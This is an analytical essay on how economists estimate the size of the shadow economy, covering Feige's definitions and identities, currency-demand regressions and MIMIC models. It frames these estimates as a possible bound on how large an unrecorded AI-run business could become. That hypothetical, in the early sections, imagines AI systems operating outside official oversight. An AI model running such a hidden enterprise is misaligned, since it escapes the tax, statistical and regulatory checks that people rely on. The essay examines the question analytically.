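# Shadow economy size estimates as a bound on unobserved economic activity

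## What it means for economic activity to go unrecorded

The shadow economy is otherwise legal production that people conceal from the authorities to avoid taxes or rules. It includes a builder who takes cash and writes no invoice, and a restaurant that pays half its kitchen staff off the books. Economists have been trying to measure it since the late 1950s, and their best-known estimates run from about 10 to over 30 percent of a country's output. They had tax policy and economic statistics in mind, but the estimates are also relevant to the newer question of how large a business run by AI systems could grow without anyone recording it.

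Unrecorded activity is hard to define, largely because there is more than one kind of record. An activity can be missing from the tax rolls but included in official output figures, or missing from both but familiar to everyone on the street where it happens.

### Value added and turnover

All of these estimates use gross domestic product (GDP) as their yardstick. GDP is the value added by all production in a country in a year. A business's value added is its sales minus the goods and services it buys from others. *Current accounts*, an extract from an older edition of the European Union's accounting rules, describes value added as the value generated by any unit engaged in production.

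A bakery that sells bread for 100 and spends 60 on flour, electricity and packaging has a turnover of 100 and value added of 40, which covers its wages and profit. The other 60 already counts as sales by the miller, the power company and the box maker, so adding up every business's turnover would count it twice.

The difference between revenue and value added matters when comparing a single firm with a percentage of GDP. A trader who buys goods for 95 million and resells them for 100 million has revenue of 100 million but adds only 5 million in value. If the statistical office has no record of him, but his suppliers report their own sales properly, about 5 million of production is missing from GDP. Much the same applies to an online business that spends most of its revenue on stock, advertising and computing.

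GDP also excludes some activities by definition. Cooking and cleaning for one's own household are not counted, according to the OECD handbook *Measuring the Non-Observed Economy* (2002). Tax evasion and capital flight are also excluded because they are not acts of production, so large sums can move in secret without making GDP wrong.

### A hidden economy for every rule

Writers use more than twenty names for hidden economic activity, often as if they were interchangeable. In *Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement of Unobserved Economies*, the American economist Edgar Feige (2016) classifies these economies by which rules people break. All of them involve non-compliance and the secrecy it encourages, but the rules differ, and Feige concludes that there are as many unobserved economies as there are sets of rules to break. For example, evading currency controls creates a black market in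 foreign exchange, and evading the Soviet Union's production quotas and price controls created what became known as the second, or parallel, economy. Each economy has its own participants and size, so a percentage for "the hidden economy" means little unless it specifies which rules are being broken.

Unreported income is income that someone was legally required to declare to the tax authority but did not. Feige's definition also includes overstated deductions and credits. Unreported income does not always mean that production is missing from GDP. Someone who sells shares at a profit and does not declare it has unreported income, but GDP is unaffected because a capital gain is not production. A plumber who hides half his jobs also has unreported income, and those jobs are production, but GDP still includes them if the statistical office corrects its figures for under-reporting by plumbers.

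The illegal economy consists of goods and services that the criminal law forbids outright, such as narcotics in most countries, and ordinary services from people with no authority to provide them, such as unlicensed doctors. International accounting rules include both in GDP, provided there is real production and a willing buyer. The United States leaves illegal production out, so measured output can rise when a state legalises marijuana, even if production hasn't increased. Feige sees such inconsistencies, between countries and over time, as a reason to count illegal production everywhere.

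The informal economy is the hardest to define, and Feige says the profession has no agreed definition. The United Nations' *Informal economy*, a chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (the international rulebook for compiling GDP), describes it as productive activity that formal arrangements such as registration, taxation, social security and labour law do not cover, "in law or in practice". This definition does not require secrecy, and it includes an unregistered taxi service but not drug dealing. From here on, an informal business means one that is unregistered or does not comply with tax and labour rules, whether or not it hides. Many such businesses make no effort to hide, so the OECD handbook warns against confusing the informal sector with underground production, although the two may overlap.

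"Underground production" is the statisticians' term for what most people mean by the shadow economy. The accounting rules define it as legal production that people deliberately conceal from public authorities to avoid taxes, social security contributions, legal standards such as minimum wages, or paperwork, including statistical questionnaires. The best-known estimates come from the Austrian economist Friedrich Schneider and various co-authors, whose definitions vary somewhat. *Shadow Economies Around the World* (Medina and Schneider 2018) gives a broad definition, which covers activities and income that circumvent regulation, taxation or observation, and a narrow one close to the statisticians' own. Medina and Schneider concede that criminals leave some of the same traces as people evading tax on legal work, especially cash in circulation, so estimates for a whole economy usually cannot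 separate the two. The estimates therefore probably include some crime, whichever definition a paper uses.

Medina and Schneider also write that national accounts do not capture shadow activities, but in concept GDP covers all production, formal or informal, and statisticians are supposed to estimate the parts they cannot see. The United Nations chapter calls it a common misconception that GDP is too low because it omits informal businesses. A shadow economy of 20 percent therefore does not, by definition, mean that about a fifth of production is missing from GDP. How well statisticians estimate the unseen parts is an empirical question, and discussing it requires two more terms.

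### Feige's identities, with numbers

The non-observed economy is production missing from the basic data, such as business surveys and tax files, that statisticians use to compile GDP. The OECD handbook gives five reasons why production might be missing. It may be underground, illegal, informal or done by households for their own use, or the data collection may have gaps. The unrecorded economy is the smaller amount still missing from published GDP after statisticians have added their estimates for hidden activity.

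Neither term overlaps neatly with "informal". The United Nations chapter has some useful cases:

- A household that lets rooms by the night is informal, but a tourism survey may pick up the income.
- Teaching assistants may be informal and observed.
- A small food producer may be properly registered and still too small for any survey to reach.
- A large corporation that understates its sales is entirely formal, and the sales it leaves out are non-observed.

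The food producer fits a little awkwardly into Feige's framework, since he has broken no rule and nobody has asked him anything. It allows for people whom the rules exclude or do not reach, but "non-compliance" is a strange word for their situation.

Feige ties the terms together in a few accounting identities. In simplified symbols, let E be true output, O the part that the basic data show directly, and N the non-observed part. Then

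E = O + N

and N is itself a sum of underground, illegal and informal production:

N = U + I + F

(Household production for own use goes in with the informal part here, and gaps in data collection go in with the underground part. An activity that is both informal and underground has to go in one box only, or the sum counts it twice.) The statistical office then estimates some fraction of N, which Feige calls β, and adds it to what it observed. Recorded GDP is

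R = O + βN

and the unrecorded economy is the remainder:

E − R = (1 − β)N

Suppose true output is 110. The basic data show 95 of it, and the other 15 is non-observed: say 9 underground, 2 illegal and 4 informal. The statistical office manages to estimate 80 percent of the 15, which is 12. It publishes a GDP of 95 + 12 = 107, and 3 is missing. All of these numbers are invented for illustration, but they show how one country can honestly report several quite different "hidden economies":

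| What the figure measures | Amount | Share of true output |
|---|---|---|
| Underground production (the shadow economy, narrowly defined) | 9 | 8.2% |
| Non-observed economy | 15 | 13.6% |
| The statistical office's adjustment | 12 | 10.9% |
| Unrecorded economy | 3 | 2.7% |

A non-observed share of about 14 percent thus leaves under 3 percent unrecorded. Adding the 15 to the published 107 would give 122, which overstates the economy by 12 because it counts the adjustment twice.

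The size of the unrecorded part depends on β. If the office captures only half of the 15, the unrecorded part rises to 7.5, or nearly 7 percent of true output. If it makes no adjustment, the non-observed and unrecorded economies are the same size. The office knows the 95 and its own estimate of 12, but it can't calculate β without knowing the 15. It can also overestimate hidden production. If it puts the figure at 18, published GDP comes to 113, which is more than the country produced.

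The office has not found a single hidden business in any of these cases. An adjustment adds a quantity to a total, usually for a particular industry, without naming any businesses. It may be based on a survey of household spending or a comparison of hours worked with hours declared. The AI question therefore needs its own definition of the business involved. An unrecorded AI-run enterprise is a business that is operated mainly by AI systems and whose output and income appear in no official record as its own. Such a business could belong to the missing 3, but it could just as well belong to the 12. In that case, published GDP could include its output in an estimate for online retail, even though no official knew the business existed.

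### Hidden from whom

Feige compares the whole field to the observer effect in physics, in which measuring something disturbs it. People change what they do when someone is watching, and he lists the tax authority, agencies that enforce regulations, statistical agencies and researchers as the watchers. For businesses, the list should also include banks, customers and neighbours, since they see a good deal too and each sees something different.

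The statistician wants totals and can often get them from buyers. As the OECD handbook points out, buyers of underground goods have no reason to hide their purchases, so a survey of household spending may pick up what a survey of producers misses. The tax authority works with named people and firms, using their own declarations and third-party reports from sources such as employers and banks. The police or a licensing inspector may know all about a business and leave it alone because closing it would take effort or cause resentment. A bank sees the amount, date and parties to a payment, but often not what changed hands or whether anyone declared it. Cash leaves no paper trail, which is why Feige treats it as a natural tool for concealment. The customer knows what was sold and at what price but seldom knows anything about the seller's taxes, while the neighbour sees signs of activity such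 as the van, the deliveries and the lights on at midnight.

A hairdresser who works from her kitchen for cash, with no licence and no tax return, leaves no record with the tax authority or a bank. Her customers know what she does, her neighbours can guess, and the statistical office may count her haircuts in GDP by using what households say they spend. Another business might invoice every sale and take payment by bank transfer, but invent half the expenses on its tax return. Its bank and customers see the sales, and a statistician who surveys its output gets a true answer. It deceives only the tax authority, and only about its costs. Both businesses count as part of the hidden economy under some definition, but it is hard to name a sense in which they are equally hidden.

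The observers also differ in what they can do to a business, which affects how hard it tries to hide its activity from each of them. A seller has much more to fear from a tax inspector than from a customer, and it needs customers. An estimate based on tax audits therefore measures concealment from tax inspectors, and it will differ from an estimate based on another observer's accounts even if both are accurate.

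### The inference from hidden output to hidden AI businesses

The remaining sections examine the following argument. Economists find that between a tenth and a third of output goes unmeasured, in rich and poor countries alike, despite tax inspectors, business registers and banks that report to the state. If that much human activity can stay out of the records year after year, then official record-keeping is not very good at detecting activity. A large enterprise run by AI systems might therefore stay unrecorded too, and the size of the shadow economy gives a rough idea of how large that enterprise could be.

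The inference needs four things to be true:

- The figure is right. The estimates have to measure hidden production with tolerable accuracy, as opposed to picking up changes in how people use cash or the choices of whoever built the model.
- The activity is unseen. Production that an inspector knows about and tolerates counts towards some of these percentages, and so does production that the statistical office has already imputed, meaning estimated and added to GDP. The inference needs output that escapes notice altogether.
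- One enterprise can hold much of it. A hidden 15 out of 110 could be three large concerns or a million people doing a little on the side, and Feige's identities come out the same either way.
- AI systems face the same limits as people. The estimates describe businesses whose owners need premises, a way of taking payment and staff who keep quiet. An AI-run business may need less of some of these, and it needs other things, computing power for one, that a kitchen hairdresser does not.

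## Estimates from the demand for cash

Cash leaves no paper trail, so people who want to hide income have a reason to use it. Nobody can observe those transactions, but central banks know how many notes and coins are in circulation outside the banks. From that total, the currency-demand method subtracts an estimate of the cash people would hold for ordinary reasons and attributes the rest to hidden transactions. It then converts the hidden cash into hidden income, and most of the disagreement is about this step.

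### Cagan's wartime dollars

*The Demand for Currency Relative to Total Money Supply* (Cagan, 1958) tracks cash as a share of the American money supply, meaning cash plus the public's deposits at commercial banks. Economists have long expected cash to disappear gradually as banking spreads, and the share did fall from over 30 percent in 1879 to just over 7 percent in 1930. It then climbed to 20 percent during the Second World War and was still 15 percent in 1955.

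By 1945 Americans held about $10 billion more cash than the 1940 share would have implied. Cagan tried to estimate how much of this each of the usual explanations could account for. Even if the army had paid all its wages in banknotes, soldiers would have added about $0.9 billion. Workers who moved to war industries and couldn't get credit in a new town accounted for at most $0.23 billion. Travel, another explanation, fell early in the war. Inflation explained most of the growth in large bills, which many people took as a sign of black markets, since the average cheque had grown almost as fast as the average bill. That left the income tax, which had risen steeply at the start of the war.

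Cagan then estimated how much unreported income the extra cash could account for. In June 1940, individuals and unincorporated businesses held 15.5 percent of their money as cash. At the same rate they would have held $12.4 billion in June 1945, but they held $23.2 billion, an excess of $10.8 billion. Tax evaders would have held some cash anyway, so he solved M = 10.8 + 0.155M and got $12.8 billion as the money held against unreported income. He converted this to income by multiplying it by velocity, the annual income that each unit of money supports. The velocity of all personal money was 1.66 in 1945, but wartime savings had increased that year's balances, so he also tried the 1940 and 1950 values of 1.84 and 1.96. His estimates of unreported income ranged from $21 to $25 billion, which Feige put at 9 to 10 percent of GDP.

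That is a lot of income for small businesses to hide. Cagan thought that most evasion had to come from unincorporated firms and independent professionals, since employers withheld tax from wages and corporations had auditors, and his range equals 50 to 60 percent of all non-corporate business income. He also had an independent figure to compare it with. It took the Commerce Department's estimate of personal income, adjusted it to match the tax definition and subtracted what people had declared, which left about $15 billion. He concluded that evasion explained 60 to 70 percent of the wartime rise in cash, and perhaps all of it if evaders hoard more than other people do. (At least one did. Cagan's footnotes include a dentist from the Dallas area who kept $20,000 of unreported income in a coffee can, which his wife threw out. He searched the city dump for it so thoroughly that the whole town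 heard about it, as did the tax investigators.)

The $15 billion was already in the official income statistics, because the calculation started from them, and was missing only from tax returns. If people used Cagan's extra cash to hide the same income, it was evidence of unreported income, not of a gap in measured national output. Later authors often presented similar estimates as a percentage by which GDP was too low. *The Demand for Currency Approach and the Size of the Shadow Economy* (Ahumada, Alvaredo and Canavese, 2006) mentions a similar objection by Caridi and Passerini, who argued in 2001 that cash can indicate the amount of tax evasion but not how complete the statistics are.

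### From a fixed ratio to a regression

The method was mostly unused until 1977, when Peter Gutmann revived it in a simpler form. Gutmann assumed that taxes and regulation cause the hidden economy, that hidden trade uses only cash, that nothing except taxes and regulation changes the ratio of cash to checking deposits, and that there was no hidden economy at some past date. He used the ratio at that date as the normal ratio for every later year.

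Suppose that in the base year people held 20 in cash and 100 in deposits, so the normal ratio of cash to deposits is 0.2. Years later they hold 60 in cash and 200 in deposits. Legal trade should need 0.2 × 200 = 40 in cash, so the other 20 is counted as hidden. If recorded income is 1,200, then legal money of 240 has a velocity of 5, and at the same velocity the hidden 20 supports an income of 100. But suppose deposits had grown to 400 because more people paid by cheque. Legal trade should then need 80 in cash, which is more than the 60 people hold, so the estimate of the hidden economy is negative. Pickhardt and Sarda (2010), in *The size of the underground economy in Germany*, note that the fixed ratio gives negative results for Germany and almost every other industrialised country.

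In 1979 Feige proposed another monetary estimate, which allowed for hidden payments by cheque. He multiplied the whole money stock, including deposits, by its velocity to get the value of all transactions. He assumed that the ratio of transactions to income had stayed constant since some year without hidden trade, used that ratio to infer total income, and subtracted official income to get hidden income. For Germany in 1980 this approach gives 27 percent of national product, against 7.5 to 12.6 percent in four currency-demand estimates that Pickhardt and Sarda collected. *Estimating Unaccounted Income*, a chapter of an Indian study, reports that both Gutmann's and Feige's approaches proved "seriously wanting" for India, and turns to a third.

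That third approach is the one most later work uses. Vito Tanzi developed it in the early 1980s from a regression in Cagan's paper, and published annual estimates for the United States from 1930 to 1980. A regression fits an equation to past data, so it can allow for several influences on cash at once, where Gutmann had to assume all but one of them away. In the general form that Ahumada and colleagues give, the equation is

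C = A (1 + T)^α × Y^β × e^(−γi)

Here C is the cash the public holds, Y is recorded income, i is the interest rate (or inflation), which measures the cost of holding cash, and T is a measure of the incentive to hide, usually taxes as a share of income. A is a constant, and the regression estimates it along with α, β and γ. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Fit the equation to many years of data.
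2. Predict each year's cash with the actual tax rate.
3. Predict it again with T set to zero, and treat the difference between the two predictions as hidden cash. (Some authors subtract from actual cash instead.)
4. Multiply hidden cash by a velocity to get hidden income.

Step 3 applies the equation to a country with no taxes, but none of the data come from such a country. Some studies instead use the lowest tax rate on record, but then they measure only the growth in hidden cash since the year of that rate. Either way, the estimate includes only cash use that depends on taxes. A drug dealer would use cash at any tax rate, so the estimate leaves out much of his trade.

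J. Thomas re-ran Tanzi's American model on the same years and found that the relationship broke in 1945, and that the tax variable was no longer statistically significant after 1946. Without a tax effect, the model gives no hidden cash from which to calculate the size of the hidden economy. Feige (1986), in *A Re-Examination of the 'Underground Economy' in the United States*, argued that Tanzi's errors in specifying and implementing the model made his estimates significantly too low. By 1999 Tanzi himself was sceptical about estimates of this kind because the results varied so widely.

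### Which velocity?

Nobody can observe velocity in the hidden economy, so researchers usually assume it equals velocity in the legal economy. The legal economy has more than one velocity, however, and the estimate depends on which one they use.

Estimates from the same data and regression can differ more than threefold, depending on whether hidden cash is compared with all legal money or only with legal cash. For example, a country might have a recorded income of 1,000, with the public holding 100 in cash and 200 in bank deposits. If a regression attributes 10 of the cash to hidden transactions, legal money is 290. Each unit of it supports 1,000 ÷ 290 = 3.4 of income, so at the same rate the hidden 10 supports about 34, or 3.4 percent of recorded income. If an economist counts only cash, the legal amount is 90, each unit supports 1,000 ÷ 90 = 11.1 of income, and the hidden economy comes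 to 111, or about 11 percent of recorded income.

The first calculation is easier to defend. People in the legal economy make most payments from bank deposits, so income is large relative to cash even if notes don't change hands quickly. Hidden payments have to be made in cash, so the velocity of hidden cash is better compared with the velocity of all the money that legal traders use. The right figure could be lower than that, because hidden earners may avoid buying property or shares that would attract attention and keep more of their savings as cash, so that each note supports less income. It could also be a little higher, because broad definitions of money include savings deposits that nobody uses for payments.

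Authors have chosen very different measures of money and velocities. Tanzi used a narrow measure, roughly cash and checking accounts, with velocities between 2 and 7. A study of Spain used a very broad one, with an average velocity of 1.15. In *The Shadow Economy in International Comparison* (2010), the German economist Ulrich Thießen writes that many papers don't state their assumptions. He ran simulations for rich countries with different velocities and found that earlier estimates appeared to rest on the very high end of the possible range. These include estimates from MIMIC models, which infer hidden activity from its supposed causes and effects but usually take their level from a cash estimate. With a velocity like that of ordinary broad money, Thießen's figures fell far enough to agree with the evidence from individual people and firms.

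Using a borrowed velocity also requires that it be stable. Hanousek and Palda (2004) argue in *Mission Implausible III* that velocity and similar quantities changed too quickly for money-based estimates to work at all in the former communist countries, which are among the countries where people most wanted an estimate.

### Fifteen percent of Australia

Between 1999 and 2002 the Australian economist Christopher Bajada published estimates that put his country's underground economy at around 15 percent of GDP. Newspapers reported the figure, which was awkward for the Australian Bureau of Statistics because the bureau believed it had measured GDP to within 1 or 2 percent. Breusch (2005), in *Australia's Cash Economy*, rebuilt the calculation and found two separate faults.

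Bajada's regression used quarterly data from 1966 to 1996 and explained cash by income, interest, inflation, consumer spending, taxes and welfare benefits, with most of these in logarithms. To find the legal part of the cash, he predicted cash holdings with the tax and welfare terms left out. Breusch reproduced the published series almost exactly, and then showed that nearly all of it came from one variable. To a close approximation,

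hidden economy (% of GDP) = K × (T^0.061 − 1)

where T is income tax as a percentage of GDP in the previous quarter, K is net national income as a percentage of GDP (79 to 84 in these years), and 0.061 is the regression's coefficient on the logarithm of the tax rate. This formula captures 98.7 percent of the original result. Bajada's estimate of the underground economy was therefore, in effect, a transformation of the Australian tax rate, and it rose and fell with it.

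With T at 15 and K at 81, 15 to the power 0.061 is 1.180, so the estimate of Australia's hidden economy is 81 × 0.180, or about 14.5 percent of GDP. If the same tax rate is written as a decimal, 0.15, the regression fits the data equally well, with the same coefficient of 0.061 and a different constant. But 0.15 to the power 0.061 is 0.891, so the estimate becomes 81 × (0.891 − 1), or about −8.9 percent. Over the whole period, the decimal form gives meaningless estimates of −8 to −11 percent of GDP.

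This happens because the equation uses the logarithm of T, income tax as a share of GDP. Leaving out the log T term is the same as setting T to 1. If T is in percentages, the comparison is with an Australia where income tax is 1 percent of GDP. If T is a decimal, the comparison is with an Australia where income tax is 100 percent of GDP, and because cash holdings rise with taxes in the equation, estimated "legal" cash exceeds total cash. When Breusch measured the tax rate as a deviation from its average, which makes the units irrelevant, the estimated underground economy ranged from −1.5 to +0.8 percent of GDP.

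The (1 + T) in the general equation avoids the worst of this, because zero tax is zero in any units. The estimate still depends somewhat on the units, though, because a 15% tax enters the regression as 1.15 if T is a fraction and as 16 if T is a percentage, and the two regressions fit curves of different shapes. Ahumada and colleagues point out that an exponential form would remove this dependence.

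Breusch's second objection is about velocity and doesn't depend on the first. Bajada set the velocity of hidden cash equal to recorded income divided by legal cash, as in the second calculation of the worked example. Australians make most of their payments through banks, so this ratio was between 24 and 30. The ratio of income to a broad measure of money was 1.3 to 2.4, and other studies of this kind had mostly used values between 2 and 7. The estimate is proportional to the velocity, so a more reasonable velocity reduces it from 15 percent to one or two percent.

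Thießen reports that an analyst later cut a 15 percent estimate for Australia by up to two-thirds. Critics found double counting in the new figures as well, and the revised paper was never published.

### The elasticity correction

Ahumada and colleagues found a different problem, which is that the equation is generally inconsistent with the assumption that cash has the same velocity in the hidden and legal economies. The exponent β is the income elasticity of the demand for cash. If β is 0.7, a 1 percent rise in income raises cash holdings by 0.7 percent, so a larger economy needs less cash per unit of income and its cash has a higher velocity. The hidden economy is normally smaller than the legal one, so if both follow the same equation, as the method assumes, hidden cash must have the lower velocity. The two velocities are equal only if β is exactly 1 or the two economies are the same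 size. Many authors estimated a β clearly different from 1 but still assumed equal velocities.

The correction is short. Write the equation once for legal cash and once for hidden cash:

C_legal = A × Y_legal^β × e^(−γi)

C_hidden = A × Y_hidden^β × e^(−γi)

Dividing the second by the first removes A and the interest term, which leaves C_hidden/C_legal = (Y_hidden/Y_legal)^β. Hence

Y_hidden/Y_legal = (C_hidden/C_legal)^(1/β)

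In the worked example, hidden cash was 10 and legal cash was 90, a ratio of 0.111. If the elasticity β is 1, the hidden economy is 11.1 percent of the legal one, as before. If β is 0.7, the ratio of the hidden economy to the legal one is 0.111 to the power 1/0.7, or about 4.3 percent. If β is above 1, the estimate is higher than 11.1 percent.

Ahumada and colleagues applied this to published estimates from several countries. Pickhardt and Sarda did the same for Gebhard Kirchgässner's 1983 estimate for Germany.

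| Country and year | Income elasticity | Published estimate (% of recorded economy) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1983 | 0.51 | 56 | 32 |
| Australia, 1990–2000 | 0.85 | 14.6 | 10.4 |
| Norway, 1978 | 0.66 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Germany, 1980 | 0.42 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| Austria, 1998 | 2.04 | 9.1 | 30.9 |
| Tanzania, 1990 | 2.32 | 33.2 | 62.2 |

The corrected column is an exercise, as Ahumada and colleagues call it, and not a set of better estimates. They describe the econometrics in the underlying studies as "rather basic" and say they don't claim to have found the right velocities. The correction also doesn't resolve Breusch's second objection, because it still assumes that hidden cash follows the same equation as legal cash, even though legal traders can also pay by cheque and hidden ones mostly cannot.

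Kirchgässner's regression implies a long-run elasticity of 0.129 ÷ (1 − 0.692) = 0.419, so the correction reduces the German ratio from 0.088 to 0.088 to the power 1/0.419, or 0.003. This implies that a mark of cash in the hidden economy supported about one twenty-ninth as much income as a mark in the legal economy, which is hard to believe even if people in the hidden economy hoarded cash. The problem may be partly that individual people and firms economise on cash as they grow richer, while the correction treats a small hidden sector as if it were one small household. A small hidden economy could instead consist of prosperous people who each hide a little income.

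The table shows that the published figures depend heavily on an estimated exponent that few readers would have noticed. The error also affects other methods. Pickhardt and Sarda took a MIMIC series for Germany that peaked at more than 16 percent of GDP and rescaled it to the corrected figure for 1980. The rescaled series never reached 0.6 percent.

Cash habits change slowly, so many versions of the equation use last year's cash to help explain this year's. But last year's cash already included some hidden cash, as did the cash of every earlier year in the data. *The monetary method to measure the shadow economy* (Ahumada, Alvaredo and Canavese, 2008) shows that such an equation gives a level only if the size of the hidden economy at the start is already known. The regression therefore still needs Gutmann's assumption of a base year with no hidden economy, which it had seemed to make unnecessary.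 Kirchgässner's equation was of this type, so even the corrected 0.3 percent may be wrong. Three decades later, Kirchgässner (2016) wrote in *On Estimating the Size of the Shadow Economy* that the currency-demand approach "can lead to highly implausible results" and may largely overestimate the shadow economy.

### Marks abroad, hoards and card payments

Pickhardt and Sarda also made an estimate of their own for Germany, which is useful mainly because it shows what each assumption contributes. They went back to Gutmann's approach but dropped his fixed ratio. In its place they assumed that Germans in 1960 held all the cash they would ever need for legal purposes, and that any cash beyond that amount was hidden. They then relaxed this one step at a time:

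| Assumption about cash | Hidden economy in 1980 (% of GDP) | In 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above the 1960 amount is hidden | 32.3 | 21.8 |
| Legal cash rises with prices | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| Legal cash also rises with population | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| Cash held outside Germany does not count | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The last step, adjusting for Deutsche Marks held abroad, alone removes about a third of the estimate. Foreigners held many Deutsche Marks, and notes kept abroad have nothing to do with German tax evasion. But the central bank can't count those notes, so the adjustment is itself estimated by regression. The dollar has the same problem on a larger scale. The blog post *Edgar Feige on currency hoarding* reproduces an abstract that calls the large estimates of American cash abroad "spurious" because they change a great deal with the assumptions behind them. If fewer dollars are abroad, more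 must be in the United States, which raises any cash estimate of American tax evasion.

The German series also moves for reasons that have little to do with hidden work. Cash in circulation fell sharply at the end of 2001, just before euro notes and coins arrived on 1 January 2002. Without an adjustment, the estimated hidden economy drops from 25.4 percent of GDP in 2000 to 10.7 percent in 2001. The table uses figures that smooth this out. Between 1986 and 1987 the final series jumps from 13.3 to 17.7 percent, which Pickhardt and Sarda attribute mainly to a withholding tax. Savers who withdraw money from the bank to avoid a tax on their interest may well be hiding income, but they aren't producing anything extra. At the end of 2007, almost six years after the changeover, 14 billion old marks had not been returned, presumably because they were souvenirs, had been lost, or belonged to people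 who distrusted the euro. Subtracting them lowers the 2007 estimate from 9.4 to 8.5 percent.

The choice of 1960 as the year without a hidden economy is also arbitrary. Starting from 1965 lowers the estimate for 1970 from 6.4 to 3.8 percent, though by 2008 the difference is less than one percentage point. Pickhardt and Sarda's final series is close to several of the estimates they had called faulty, and they say it might be too high or too low.

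As people take up cards and transfers, legal trade needs less cash, so an equation fitted to earlier decades will overestimate how much it uses. Total cash may then fall while hidden trade grows, and the estimate of hidden cash could shrink or turn negative, much as Gutmann's did when deposits grew. Pickhardt and Sarda wanted to adjust for new payment methods but found no adequate data.

Some hidden income may also end up in bank accounts, through money laundering or because it was never paid in cash, and Pickhardt and Sarda had no data on that either. A business that sells online and takes payment by card or transfer doesn't add to the demand for banknotes as the kitchen hairdresser does, so a cash estimate would miss all the income it keeps off its tax return.

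## Estimates from the MIMIC model

The MIMIC (multiple indicators, multiple causes) model combines several traces of hidden activity with several factors thought to make people hide income, whereas a cash estimate relies on one trace. Schneider's world tables come from the MIMIC model.

### Causes, indicators and a variable nobody measures

A latent variable is a quantity that statisticians can't observe but can infer from other data. Psychologists treat intelligence as one because they can't measure it directly but expect it to affect scores on several different tests. Arnold Zellner worked on the statistics of unobserved variables in 1970, and Karl Jöreskog and Arthur Goldberger set out the MIMIC model in 1975. In 1984 Bruno Frey and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann applied the model to the hidden economies of 17 OECD countries. Schneider and his co-authors later extended it to most of the world.

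The model has two parts. The structural equation describes what drives the shadow economy, here with three causes:

η = γ₁ × tax burden + γ₂ × regulation + γ₃ × unemployment + ζ

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the shadow economy, each γ is the strength of one cause, and ζ is an error term for everything else. The measurement equations describe how the shadow economy shows itself, with one equation for each indicator:

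cash = λ₁η + ε₁

labour force participation = λ₂η + ε₂

economic growth = λ₃η + ε₃

Higher taxes and more rules give people a reason to hide their work, and unemployment leaves them with fewer official jobs to choose from. Hidden work then raises the demand for cash, and people who give up official jobs for it drop out of the labour force figures. Growth is a less obvious indicator. A large shadow economy might take customers from official firms, but it might also bring them some, because people spend much of their hidden income in ordinary shops.

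No data set contains η, but it appears in both parts, so it can be substituted out. For cash this gives

cash = λ₁γ₁ × tax burden + λ₁γ₂ × regulation + λ₁γ₃ × unemployment + error

Apart from the error, this equation contains only observable variables and coefficients. Estimation finds the coefficients that best reproduce how the causes and indicators move together across countries and years.

### Why one coefficient has to be fixed by hand

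Suppose that when the tax burden rises by one unit, cash rises by 0.2 and labour force participation falls by 0.1. Then λ₁γ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂γ₁ = −0.1, so λ₂ = −0.5λ₁. A change in the shadow economy therefore moves participation half as far as cash, in the opposite direction.

But the data can't separate λ₁ from γ₁. A λ₁ of 1 with a γ₁ of 0.2 fits as well as 2 with 0.1 or 10 with 0.02. Doubling every λ while halving every γ and the error ζ leaves the predictions about cash, participation and growth unchanged. Even −1 with −0.2 fits, although η would then rise when the shadow economy shrinks.

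The researcher therefore has to pick a value for one coefficient, which economists call normalization. Medina and Schneider (2019), in *Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy*, set the coefficient on cash to 1 in every version of their model. This gives η a unit and a direction, and the estimation can find all the other coefficients relative to it. (Critics dispute how researchers make this choice, but some choice is unavoidable.)

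The next step is to set ζ to zero and calculate η for each country and year from its causes. Standardised coefficients apply to causes measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely each cause varies. Suppose the coefficient is 0.3 for taxes and 0.2 for unemployment. A country whose taxes are one standard deviation above average and whose unemployment is one below scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A country that scores −0.4 has a smaller estimated shadow economy. These scores aren't percentages of GDP, so 0.1 doesn't mean 10 percent, and a negative score can't be a size. A country with average causes scores zero whether 5 percent or 50 percent of its output is hidden.

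### From an index to a percentage

To get percentages, researchers take an estimate from some other method and scale the index to match it. This is calibration, or benchmarking. For one country over time, the usual formula is

shadow economy in year t = (index in year t ÷ index in base year) × outside estimate for the base year

Say the index falls from 1.00 in the base year to 0.90 ten years later. One economist has a cash study that put the shadow economy at 30 percent of GDP in the base year, and another has a study that put it at 15 percent:

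| | Index | With a benchmark of 30% | With a benchmark of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1.00 | 30% | 15% |
| Ten years later | 0.90 | 27% | 13.5% |

Both columns are consistent with the same model and data. The model supplies only the relative change, a fall of one tenth in each column. The level comes entirely from the outside study, which therefore also determines whether the fall is 3 percentage points or 1.5. If the benchmark for one country also sets the scale for others, any error in it carries over to their estimates in proportion.

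The formula makes sense only if zero on the index means no shadow economy. The estimation doesn't determine that zero point either, so researchers have to shift the scores onto a suitable scale, and critics have objected to how they do it. Medina and Schneider acknowledge in their 2018 paper that it isn't clear which calibration procedure is the best or most reliable. They take their own starting values from the currency-demand method, whose results can differ threefold depending only on the velocity of money chosen.

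Piotr Dybka and colleagues, whose 2017 procedure Medina and Schneider describe as promising, first estimate the shadow economy in a panel of countries with an equation for cash that includes data on electronic payments. They then use both the average and the variance of those estimates in the MIMIC model, so they don't need to hand-pick a coefficient or choose a base year. Their estimates are mostly much lower than the traditional ones. They calculated that the cash equation accounts for 97 to 98 percent of the variation in their final figures and the MIMIC model for the rest, which they describe as fine-tuning. This is one procedure applied to one set of countries, but it suggests that a table of MIMIC estimates may contain less independent evidence than its long list of variables implies.

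### What goes into the world tables

For the 2019 tables, Medina and Schneider used labour force participation, growth in GDP per head and cash as a share of broad money as indicators. The causes in their model were trade openness, GDP per head, unemployment, the tax burden and the quality of institutions. They measured the tax burden by either government consumption as a share of GDP or an index of "fiscal freedom", which is higher where taxes are lower. They measured the quality of institutions by the rule of law, control of corruption or government stability. These choices produced six versions of the model.

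Medina and Schneider write that all the causes have the expected signs and that the indicators are highly significant, but their full-sample coefficients for the causes are less consistent. Unemployment has almost no effect, and its coefficient is statistically significant in only one of six versions, at the 10 percent level. Growth has a negative coefficient in four versions and a positive one in the other two. Among the 27 advanced countries, bigger government is associated with a slightly smaller shadow economy, though not significantly so, while the fiscal freedom index has the expected sign.

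GDP per head has by far the largest coefficient of any cause in the full sample. Part of the gap between rich and poor countries in the tables therefore comes from using income as an input to the model. To address this objection, Medina and Schneider ran versions without GDP, including one that used satellite data on night lights instead, and report similar results.

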